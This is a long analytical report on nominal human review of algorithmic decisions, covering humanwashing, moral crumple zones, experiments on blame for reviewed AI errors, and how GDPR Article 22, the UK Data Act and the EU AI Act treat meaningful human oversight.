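The caseworker with two hundred files falls between the doctor and the clerk. The housing-benefit applicant would be right to think that the caseworker could have declined to sign the refusal, but wrong to think that the caseworker had examined her circumstances. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues acknowledge that people may correctly notice that a human is involved and still misunderstand the human's role, though they leave this out of their model for simplicity. Much nominal review is probably like this, so an agency can mislead applicants without saying anything false.

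In their overview for In-Mind, Langer, Baum and Laux explain how misunderstandings about human review can create unwarranted trust. They compare a hospital that fully automates its treatment plans using DocBot, an imaginary medical system, with one where doctors review DocBot's plans. Patients at the second hospital may assume that review makes the plans more accurate and that the doctor can explain and change them. If the doctor approves everything, doesn't understand DocBot's reasoning and has no authority over it, all of these assumptions are false, but the patients still trust the second hospital more.

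This account fits other research showing that people tend to expect human involvement to bring accuracy and thoroughness. However, it is an explanation and does not measure misplaced trust. To measure that, researchers would have to compare what patients think the doctors do with what the doctors actually do.

Langer and his co-authors are also concerned about the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems and aims to encourage people to adopt AI. If oversight encourages adoption but doesn't reduce risk, more people will be exposed to the same errors.

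### Humanwashing and the word "loop"

The effect may also depend on how organisations describe their systems. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title term, modelled on "greenwashing", for language that points to a human to put an AI system in the best possible light without disclosing the system's possible drawbacks. They think the phrase "human in the loop" makes this practice easier.

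They object that most decision systems contain no loop. In a remotely operated robot, sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to the motors, and the sensors then register what changed. A person who joins this loop can see the effects of one instruction and correct the next. A benefit decision usually has no such feedback. The refusal goes to the applicant, and unless she appeals, the caseworker never learns that it relied on an out-of-date payroll entry.

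Keeping a colleague "in the loop" also means keeping them informed, usually with the implication that they needn't do anything. Wilson and colleagues argue that the phrase therefore blurs the difference between receiving information and controlling a result. They accept that "loop" is accurate when people's feedback trains a model, but such training isn't designed to provide oversight.

Their criticism of the loop metaphor is sound, but dropping it would probably do little to reduce unearned acceptance. Waldman and Martin's sentence about oversight and the surname in the German letters both raised people's ratings without any mention of a loop.

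Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the human has and whether any work demonstrates it. If the human has no evident effect, they consider the claim likely to be humanwashing. Missing evidence is a good reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that reviewers are ineffective, because an organisation may never have tested them. That organisation would still be wrong to present its reviewers as a proven safeguard.

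### Organisations that cited their reviewers

Several public bodies have defended contested systems by pointing to the people who use them. In documents that Green quotes, Allegheny County said its screening tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because hotline staff were willing to use their discretion. De-Arteaga and colleagues' results partly support the county, at least for children whose risk the tool had underestimated, so citing human review is not always humanwashing.

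In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, at sentencing. The court recognised that the score could be wrong or biased, and relied on judges to use discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, defendants need a better safeguard than an untested assumption about how judges will use it.

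Austria's employment service similarly praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when people raised concerns. As Green points out, this lets an agency take credit for the algorithm's strengths and use its staff to excuse the weaknesses.

A US agency has used human involvement to avoid other safeguards. White House policy from April 2025 requires impact assessments, staff training and a chance to appeal when an AI system's output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security exempted several immigration-enforcement tools because it said it did not fully rely on their output. One was a network of border surveillance towers. The department said the towers' AI "merely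 alerts" agents to people it detects.

Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. That argument is strong for the towers, but Froude also claims more generally that people can't act independently of an AI output once they have seen it. This goes too far, since the Allegheny staff often departed from the score on their screens. Even so, the tower case shows how nominal review could do harm without persuading the public of anything. People affected by the tools may go without an appeal or an impact assessment because a human is supposedly protecting them already.

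Since November 2025, assessors in Australia have interviewed older people and entered the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, whose algorithm sets the level of home care the government will fund. Liao reports in Aged Care Guide that early official guidance said assessors would be able to override the result, but that this power was removed before the tool went live.

When an independent MP asked in February 2026 whether this was "robo aged care", the minister, Sam Rae, told Parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input", according to HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026). This was accurate in a narrow sense, because assessors supplied the input even though they couldn't change the output. An internal briefing released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) likewise describes human delegates as making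 the classification decisions, while noting that they must follow criteria set by the rules.

The assessors' presence did not satisfy people for long. At a Senate hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for if they couldn't override the tool, as reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Clients and providers complained about the tool for months, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reported that the Commonwealth Ombudsman found in October that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and that the government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

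This counts against the idea that any visible human will make people accept a system. However, the older people had met their assessors, and assessors said publicly that they could not correct results they thought wrong. The housing-benefit applicant sees only a name on a letter. Also, nominal review that reassured everyone would be unlikely to prompt a parliamentary inquiry, so public controversies can't show how common it is.

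### What a reviewer might add besides accuracy

A reviewer who corrects nothing might still show respect. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues note that many people want a human to deliver a grave medical prognosis, whoever or whatever made it. The person delivering it doesn't need any authority to change it. A caseworker would likewise show the housing-benefit applicant some respect by ringing her, listening to her and admitting that they could not change the decision.

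For a review to earn legitimacy, the caseworker would need time and would have to be honest with the applicant. A caseworker who signs the applicant's letter after four seconds has given her no attention. If she wrongly believes the caseworker can help, even a polite conversation may waste her effort. Guillaud (2026), in *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*, recounts how the researcher Antonio Aloisi was on the waiting list for an overbooked flight. Staff were there to help, but gave the two free seats to the first two people on the list without considering anyone's situation. Aloisi felt they had become mere spokespeople for the algorithm.

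A reviewer who couldn't have changed a decision can't reasonably be held accountable for it, and a caseworker who had no time to review it can be held accountable for little more than signing it. The manager who set the caseload would be a better person to hold responsible.

Another defence of nominal review is that acceptance can be valuable when the system is sound. If an algorithm is more accurate than the staff it replaced, people benefit from cooperating with it, and a reviewer who changes little may do less harm than one who interferes.

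A reviewer with no time or authority can't help people tell a sound system from a flawed one, because both would produce signed letters. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 applications and 100 of the refusals are wrong. If a caseworker signs all of them, 10 per cent of the signed refusals are wrong, the same as without the signature. If the caseworker stops 80 of the wrong refusals and none of the others, 20 of the remaining 920 are wrong, or about 2 per cent. The signature gives applicants a reason for more confidence only in the second case. An agency with a nominal reviewer would do better to publish its test results, explain its rules and offer a credible second review.

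Weak review can also be strengthened. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the AI Act, criticises the law's assumptions about human judgement but regards oversight as a necessary safeguard. Green accepts that some improvement is likely, for example if staff make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. Training can reduce automation bias, though it hasn't eliminated it.

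Such measures can't help someone who lacks the power to act on a better judgement. Australian assessors could already recognise results they considered clinically inappropriate, so they needed authority more than training. The hurried caseworker has the authority but would need fewer files.

Time pressure may also do lasting damage. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. If the same happens in offices, careful reviewers may become less careful. An organisation that promises to improve its review later would then be asking people to accept the current review while its reviewers may be getting worse.

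### Deception and harm

Nominal review can deceive people without harming them, or harm them without deceiving them, though critics often accuse it of both. Suppose 1,000 patients leave a hospital where doctors diagnose alone and are right 80 per cent of the time. They move to another because they believe its doctors check DocBot's diagnoses, but the doctors approve them all unread. If DocBot is right 90 per cent of the time, wrong diagnoses fall from 200 to 100. If it is right only 70 per cent of the time, they rise to 300. The patients are equally mistaken about the doctors in both cases, but as a group they are worse off only in the second.

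An agency could also do harm without deceiving anyone. It might announce that caseworkers spend one minute on each file, and people might accept this while the payroll errors continued.

To establish deception, researchers need to know what people believe about the reviewer, what the reviewer does, and whether the organisation's words or silence produced any false belief. The court experiments are weak evidence of deception because participants in the brief-review versions were told that the review was brief, though they may have overestimated what such a review can achieve. A more direct test would ask people to rate a procedure that has a human reviewer, show them the reviewer's true record, and ask them to rate the procedure again. A large fall in ratings would suggest that their acceptance had rested on a mistake. Proving that an organisation meant to mislead them would take other evidence,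 such as internal documents showing what its managers knew.

To establish harm, researchers need to know what would have happened without the nominal reviewer. One possibility is that a signature discourages people from appealing. In the earlier invented example, 30 of 100 wrongly refused applicants appealed, and the agency corrected 80 per cent of those cases, or 24. Suppose that adding a caseworker's signature reduces the share who appeal from 30 to 20 per cent. If the caseworker catches *x* errors before the letters go out, then

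total errors corrected = *x* + 0.8 × 0.2 × (100 − *x*) = 16 + 0.84*x*

If the caseworker catches nothing, the agency corrects only 16 errors, and eight people who would have kept their benefit lose it. The caseworker has to catch about 10 of the 100 errors to make up for the lost appeals. An agency could test whether this happens by randomly sending signed or unsigned letters and counting the appeals and corrections, though it would first need to make sure nobody lost money because of the letter they got.

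That trial would still miss the harm that most concerns Green, which is that an agency may keep using a faulty algorithm longer because the presence of a reviewer has quietened critics. Researchers could look for this by comparing how quickly agencies fix known faults before and after they introduce human sign-off, using similar agencies that don't introduce it as a comparison group.

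## Who is blamed when a reviewed decision is wrong?

When a reviewed decision is wrong, people often blame the reviewer, even for errors the reviewer had little chance of preventing. In experiments on autonomous machines, observers blamed a human more just because the machine had an override option. They usually blamed the organisation too, sometimes more than the human.

A signature that reassures the person affected can therefore expose the signer to blame. The housing-benefit applicant may take a caseworker's name on her letter to mean that somebody is responsible for the refusal. If she later proves that she had left the second job, she can blame the caseworker, even though the caseworker didn't choose the payroll database, write the software or set the target of two hundred files a day.

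### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure and so protect the technology. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash but protects the human. The operator is usually the person nearest to the accident, and had only limited control over what happened.

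This kind of blame differs from ordinary scapegoating because it results from how the system divides the work. Control passes gradually to the machine, but the rules about responsibility stay the same. In aviation, the autopilot flies most of a typical trip, yet a decades-old US regulation still makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft.

One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro for France in 2009. The plane was an Airbus, whose computers normally block any pilot action that would make it stall. Two of the three pilots had done most of their flying in Airbuses, where pilots spend more time monitoring than steering.

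1. Over the Atlantic, ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot needs those readings, so the computer handed control to the pilots and withdrew its protection against stalls.
2. A junior pilot pulled the nose up, and a stall warning sounded. The remedy was to point the nose down, but the pilot kept pulling up.
3. Another pilot tried to take over. The controls gave neither pilot any sign of what the other was doing, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back.
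4. The wings met the air at 41 degrees, when the normal angle was about 3. The computer treated this reading as invalid and stopped the warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back.
5. Four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, the plane hit the Atlantic and all 228 people on board died.

French investigators described a combination of causes, including the system's feedback and the crew's training. American news coverage focused on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control". CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced them on this plane.

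The pilots did make the fatal mistakes, but Elish argues that automation had given them little practice at flying by hand, and they then had to do it in an emergency. Regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is closer to the situation in a benefits office. Operators shut off the backup pumps because they thought the system had too much water. No instrument showed the level of cooling water directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Newspapers blamed human error, but the operators had acted on false information, as a caseworker does when the screen still shows two jobs.

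Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no radiation. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because the technician couldn't have seen the malfunction, and partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

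Elish chose these cases to illustrate how blame can fall on an operator, so they don't show how often it does.

### The safety driver in Tempe

In March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency.

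The next day, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months after the crash, federal investigators published a preliminary report that, as Elish recounts, described two problems with the software. Uber's system had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Volvo's automatic braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. With that braking on, the car would probably have stopped in time.

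The evidence against Vasquez was also serious. Prosecutors said Vasquez had been streaming a TV show on a phone (FOX 29, *Driver in deadly Tempe Uber crash pleads guilty to endangerment*). Investigators found that Vasquez had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip (Armstrong & Getty, *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case*, 2023). Motor Authority reports that they considered this failure to monitor the road the main cause of the crash.

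Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison. In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023).

The Tempe crash fits the idea of a moral crumple zone only partly. A driver who was watching the road could have braked, so Vasquez had a clearer chance to prevent the death than the pilots of Flight 447 had to prevent their crash. But Uber had made safety depend on one person staying alert while the car did nearly all the driving, and decades of research show that people do this badly. Google changed the direction of its own self-driving programme because it decided it couldn't reasonably solve this problem. Vasquez may have deserved blame and still have taken some that belonged to Uber.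 The guilty plea settled whether the driver had committed a crime, but not how blame should be divided between the driver and the company.

### Signing for an algorithm

A caseworker who signs algorithmic refusals is in a similar position to these operators. The agency's records will show who signed the applicant's letter and when, but they may not show who decided to rely on the payroll database without checking how current it was. The vendor can say its software only made a recommendation, and the managers can say the caseworker was free to disagree.

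Spatola argues that time pressure, productivity targets and managers' approval can make it rational for officials to go along with a system's output, even though they remain responsible on paper. For example, a caseworker who phones every employer will miss the daily target, and managers will notice that long before anyone notices a wrong refusal.

Clinicians face the same problem with higher stakes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a medical chatbot that recommends an unsuitable medicine, and argues that the blame shifts to the nurse whose job has become catching its errors. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, reports that traditional legal doctrine also places liability on clinicians. A physician has more training and authority than the hurried caseworker, but may know as little about how the software produced its answer.

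### An override that nobody could use

Experiments can test whether observers blame overseers for more than they control. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, varied whether a human could in theory have taken over from an autonomous machine. In one scenario, described in Dinerstein's *The Illusion of Control* (2024), 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car that swerved into traffic and badly hurt two drivers. Half read that the car also had a manual mode, which its owner had chosen not to use.

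Arnestad and colleagues report that an override option increases blame even when the human lacks the time or ability to use it. Participants condemned the owner more when a manual mode existed, and the result was similar for a surgical robot, an AI that read X-rays and an AI that picked investments. In a further experiment with 454 Americans, the option made people more likely to think the human had caused the accident and could have prevented it.

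Participants also held the manufacturer or hospital less liable when a human could have taken over, though still more liable than the human. An agency might therefore reduce its share of the blame by giving caseworkers an override button, whether or not they have time to use it. However, people might blame the caseworker less than participants blamed the car's owner, because the owner chose to let the machine drive, while the agency imposed the algorithm on the caseworker.

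*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, examines intuitions about responsibility using a hospital scenario in which an AI triage system wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. In the first experiment, 260 people rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse operating it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it. In one version the nurse had to authorise each decision, in another the nurse could step in when necessary, and in a third the system ran without human control.

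Participants held the nurse about equally responsible in the first two versions, so the distinction between a gate and a switch mattered little to them. In both versions, ratings of the nurse's responsibility differed from those in the version without human control by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect.

A second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the hospital had designed the system properly. In a proper design, the AI responded to the considerations that people would think morally decisive, and somebody understood its abilities and limits. When the design did not meet these conditions, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible but did not hold the nurse any less responsible.

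So a human overseer doesn't fully shield the people higher up from blame, at least when observers know about the design failure. But the effect was small. It explained about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings for the IT staff and 3 per cent for the board. The housing-benefit applicant would also have to find out about the faulty design, whereas the caseworker's name is on her letter.

Observers also seem to hold people more responsible for a shared mistake when their partner is a machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments about errors in bank lending. In one, 602 people read about an employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a colleague. They then divided the responsibility on a slider, where 100 meant the employee was entirely responsible.

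When the team had falsified customers' financial information, the employee's share of the blame averaged about 65 with an AI partner and 51 with a human one. When the team had misfiled applications, the shares were 65 and 54. The employee's share was higher with an AI partner in all four experiments, by 7 to 14 points. In the experiment with 602 people, about 44 per cent of this increase was associated with a belief that the human had more autonomy than the AI.

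These employees worked alongside the AI but did not formally review its output. The slider also didn't let participants blame the bank, so the experiments can't show whether the human's larger share of the blame reduced the organisation's share or only the AI's.

Courts face a similar restriction, because an AI system can't be a defendant. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for accidents involving generative AI. About a third of them assigned some fault to the AI. After learning that it couldn't legally be at fault, they often moved that share to the person using the AI or to the victim. The users were not reviewers, but the result suggests that people might also blame the applicant, for example for not appealing sooner.

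### How the overseer sees it

Overseers with no real choice tend to feel less responsible. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always showed six possible actions, but for some participants a support system had disabled all but four, two or one. Participants could also reject every action. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did.

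People who had only one action felt much less responsible for the crash than everyone else. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. Whether people had two, four or six actions made no significant difference. The version with one action is much like a caseworker's sign-off screen, which offers a recommendation to approve or decline and no alternative.

An overseer in this position could feel barely responsible while observers who know that an override existed hold them largely to blame. Nobody has measured both the overseer's and the observers' judgments of the same reviewed decision. Nyilasy and colleagues came closest in their fourth experiment, where people assigned about 64 points of responsibility to an employee working with an AI, but only 56 to themselves when they imagined being that employee. The difference was about as large when the partner was a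 human colleague, so it probably reflects a general tendency to judge ourselves more gently than others.

### The safer mistake

Blame also depends on whether the reviewer followed the algorithm. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and co-researchers asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors. In the case they considered, a patient was suing a radiologist who had missed bleeding in the patient's brain.

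| What the jurors heard about AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every case, but was blamed slightly less after agreeing with a wrong AI and considerably more after disagreeing with a correct one.

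Experiments on cancer treatment show a similar penalty. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 Americans to rate, from 1 to 7, the reasonableness of a doctor's choice of chemotherapy dose that had harmed a patient. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. The experiment repeated a scenario that Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had tested on 2,000 Americans in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

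| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Following the AI's advice raised a doctor's rating by 0.42 points for either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29 points. The doctor who rejected standard advice was rated lowest because that choice went against both the AI and normal practice. In addition, 248 German physicians judged it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it (5.31 compared with 6.03). Their judgments matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

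A reviewer who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to approve recommendations they doubt. Suppose that following a wrong recommendation costs a reviewer *F* units of blame and overriding a right one costs *O*. If *q* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, overriding carries less expected blame only when

*q* > *O* ÷ (*F* + *O*)

If both kinds of mistake bring equal blame, the reviewer should override whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right, which is also the best rule for accuracy. If we use the radiology jurors' figures, 50 for *F* and 75 for *O*, the threshold rises to 60 per cent. A caseworker who thought a refusal was 55 per cent likely to be wrong would then risk less blame by signing it. The real figures for caseworkers are unknown, but any extra blame for mistaken overrides would raise the threshold above 50 per cent.

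### When a signature should carry responsibility

Someone has to answer for a decision, and an algorithm can't. Elish agrees that this makes it reasonable to hold humans accountable. Professionals accept responsibility when they sign a prescription or a building plan, and the prospect of answering for a mistake may make them more careful.

A follow-up to the radiology experiment, Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, suggests how this could work. Its 282 mock jurors all read that a radiologist had missed a brain bleed the AI had flagged. Nearly 75 per cent found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the flag.

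Fear of a lawsuit could encourage radiologists to form their own opinion first. The researchers expect this to reduce automation bias, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, though it takes longer. Their experiment measured only jurors' reactions, so it doesn't show that doctors would read more scans correctly.

The jurors responded to the level of scrutiny, whereas in the experiments on court procedures a judge's brief review seemed about as fair as a thorough one. The jurors knew that someone had been harmed, and they were asked to judge one person's diligence. An organisation might therefore win acceptance with hasty reviews and leave its reviewers to be blamed for the haste when something goes wrong.

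Whether it is fair to hold signers responsible for an error depends first on whether they could have found the error and changed the decision.

| Person | Could they change the outcome? | Could they have discovered the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist with a flagged scan | Yes | Yes, given enough time |
| Tempe safety driver | Yes, by braking | Yes, by watching the road |
| Pilots of Flight 447 | Yes, early on | With difficulty, because the warnings misled them |
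| Caseworker with two hundred files | Yes, by declining to sign | Not from the screen |
| Australian aged-care assessor | No | Often |

Holding signers responsible can make them more careful only about things they control. A caseworker who has to sign 200 files in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, the caseworker can do 24. Threatening to punish errors in the other 176 can't make those reviews careful. It might lead the caseworker to decline to sign them, which would be useful if the agency allowed it. If it doesn't, it is fair to blame the caseworker for carelessness in the time available and for staying silent about the workload, but not for every case wrongly refused.

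The threat of blame also has to encourage careful judgement. If an agency investigates overrides that turn out badly but ignores bad approvals, its caseworkers will learn to approve the algorithm's recommendations. Telling the people who judge a reviewer how often the algorithm errs may help, since jurors in a radiology case who learned the AI's error rate were more lenient towards a doctor who had missed the same bleed.

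The organisation must remain answerable too. If the housing agency has to compensate every applicant it wrongly refuses, it has a reason to update the payroll data or hire more caseworkers. If it can instead discipline the caseworker and close the matter, the next caseworker will see the same outdated entries. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2026 Colorado law that goes some way towards this. In discrimination cases involving automated decisions, it divides responsibility between the developer of the technology and the organisation that used it, according to how much each was at fault.

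## How can real review be told from nominal review?

An outsider can often show that a review is nominal, but can seldom show that it is real without finding out whether reviewers fix mistakes. A caseworker who can't change a result, or has only seconds to consider it, isn't protecting anyone. A caseworker with full authority and twenty minutes per file might protect people, but might also approve everything. Legal rules have mostly depended on whether a human took part, though courts have started to ask companies for evidence of what that human did.

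### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a refusal of housing benefit would. An organisation can make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. It must then offer safeguards, including the chance to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

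Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If software alone refuses the housing-benefit applicant, the agency needs one of the three exceptions and must offer her a person who will reconsider. If a caseworker's signature counts as human involvement, Article 22 doesn't apply. In *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, the lawyer Thomas Helbing explains that the right to human intervention no longer applies when a person with the power to review a result on its merits has used that power, because the review has already happened. That makes sense if the caseworker read the file. But if signing the file unread also counted, the applicant would lose her right to a real review after only a nominal one.

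She could lose information too. The GDPR requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, at least those that Article 22 covers. An agency that relies on a nominal reviewer may conclude that it doesn't owe her this explanation, which she would need to discover that the payroll entry was out of date.

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, closes this loophole by taking "solely" to mean without meaningful human intervention, but someone still has to decide which interventions are meaningful.

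### A credit score that settled the matter

The EU's highest court avoided that question in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that predicts whether people will repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked for details, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the lending decisions.

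This left OQ with nobody to ask, because the lender that had made the decision generally wouldn't know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, said it had decided nothing. The CJEU solved this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

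The judgment doesn't say what a bank employee would have to do for a review to be meaningful. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, so the court didn't need to examine what happened at the bank. It placed the legal decision earlier in the process, before any bank employee was involved.

Article 22 therefore still applies to a score bought from another company if the score nearly always determines the decision, even when an employee makes that decision. It is less clear whether this reasoning covers a benefits agency that runs its own software, because the court stressed the risk of a gap in protection when three parties are involved. If it does, the test would depend on how much the software influences decisions, not how accurate it is. The test could then fail to distinguish careful caseworkers who almost always agree with an excellent algorithm from caseworkers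 who never open a file.

### Two reviewers in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the reviewers in April 2023, when it ruled on four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that software had flagged the drivers and that two members of its risk team had then made the final decision. Internal rules required these employees to consider other facts as well as the software's findings. On paper, the drivers had more protection than the housing-benefit applicant, who has one caseworker and no such rule.

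The court nevertheless found that the decisions about three of the drivers were solely automated, overturning the lower court's ruling on this point. Fountain Court (2023), a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer, reports that the court considered the reviews not "much more than a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* makes it clearer that Uber lost because it hadn't shown the reviews to be more than symbolic. The court didn't establish that nobody had read the files.

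Uber gave the court no examples or figures for cases in which its risk team had spoken to a driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently. According to TaxiPoint, the reviewers worked remotely in Kraków, the drivers had no chance to be heard, and Uber didn't make the reviewers' qualifications clear. The fourth driver's case turned out differently because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and the court accepted that this made real human intervention plausible.

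An interview is a good sign of real review because it can bring in facts the software doesn't have. But an organisation that knows courts look for interviews could give every driver a five-minute call, change no decisions, and still have records that look much like the fourth driver's.

Proof of human involvement can help a company avoid a large fine. The French data protection authority, CNIL, reports in *Automated decisions* that its Dutch counterpart fined Uber nearly €825 million in 2026 over automated suspensions and deactivations. The case concerned a "complete absence of human intervention" rather than token review. Uber disputed some of the findings and said it did not permanently deactivate drivers suspected of fraud without human review, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

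### Rules that ask for more than a human

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The UK regulator has advised that reviewers should weigh a recommendation instead of applying it routinely, and should have the authority and competence to go against it.

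The Act also relaxed the restriction on full automation. Software can now make most significant decisions that don't use especially sensitive data, such as health records, provided the organisation informs people, lets them respond, and offers human intervention and a way to contest the result. Organisations therefore have less need for a nominal reviewer to make automation lawful, although they might still use one to avoid offering these safeguards.

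Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems whether or not a person makes the final decision, so an organisation can't escape the rule by adding a reviewer. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) explains that this oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and that overseers should be able to understand and respond to anomalies. The paper criticises the Act for having no provisions on how organisations should arrange oversight or how long it should last. An agency might therefore train its caseworkers and let them override the system, but still give each of them two hundred files a day.

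Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight. The AI Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027, so organisations need to check which date applies.

### What a reviewer needs

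Researchers have tried to say what makes oversight work. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that its main purpose is to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the overseer can change the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and what would prevent it.
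- Self-control: the overseer can choose an action and carry it out, which includes being able to stay attentive.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

The first three conditions are together enough to make a person morally responsible, according to Sterz and colleagues.

The conditions also help to locate what went wrong in a particular organisation.

| Condition | Someone who lacked it | What an auditor could check |
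|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Australian aged-care assessors, who couldn't override the tool | Whether an override changes the outcome |
| Epistemic access | The caseworker whose screen shows only the old payroll entry | Whether reviewers can consult other sources, and do |
| Self-control | A person watching vehicles that almost never need help | Whether they catch fewer errors late in a shift |
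| Fitting intentions | Staff working to targets for the number of cases | What managers measure and reward |

Causal power can exist only on paper. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores what the overseer does. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that staff at Poland's job centres could formally change a person's profile, but some local managers discouraged or even prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above.

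Giving reviewers an explanation of the algorithm's output doesn't guarantee epistemic access either. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients, sometimes with advice from a machine-learning system. When the advice was wrong and came with a simple, limited explanation, the clinicians' choices were significantly less accurate. The explanation for the housing-benefit refusal would be that the applicant's combined pay was over the limit, and the caseworker would probably find that convincing.

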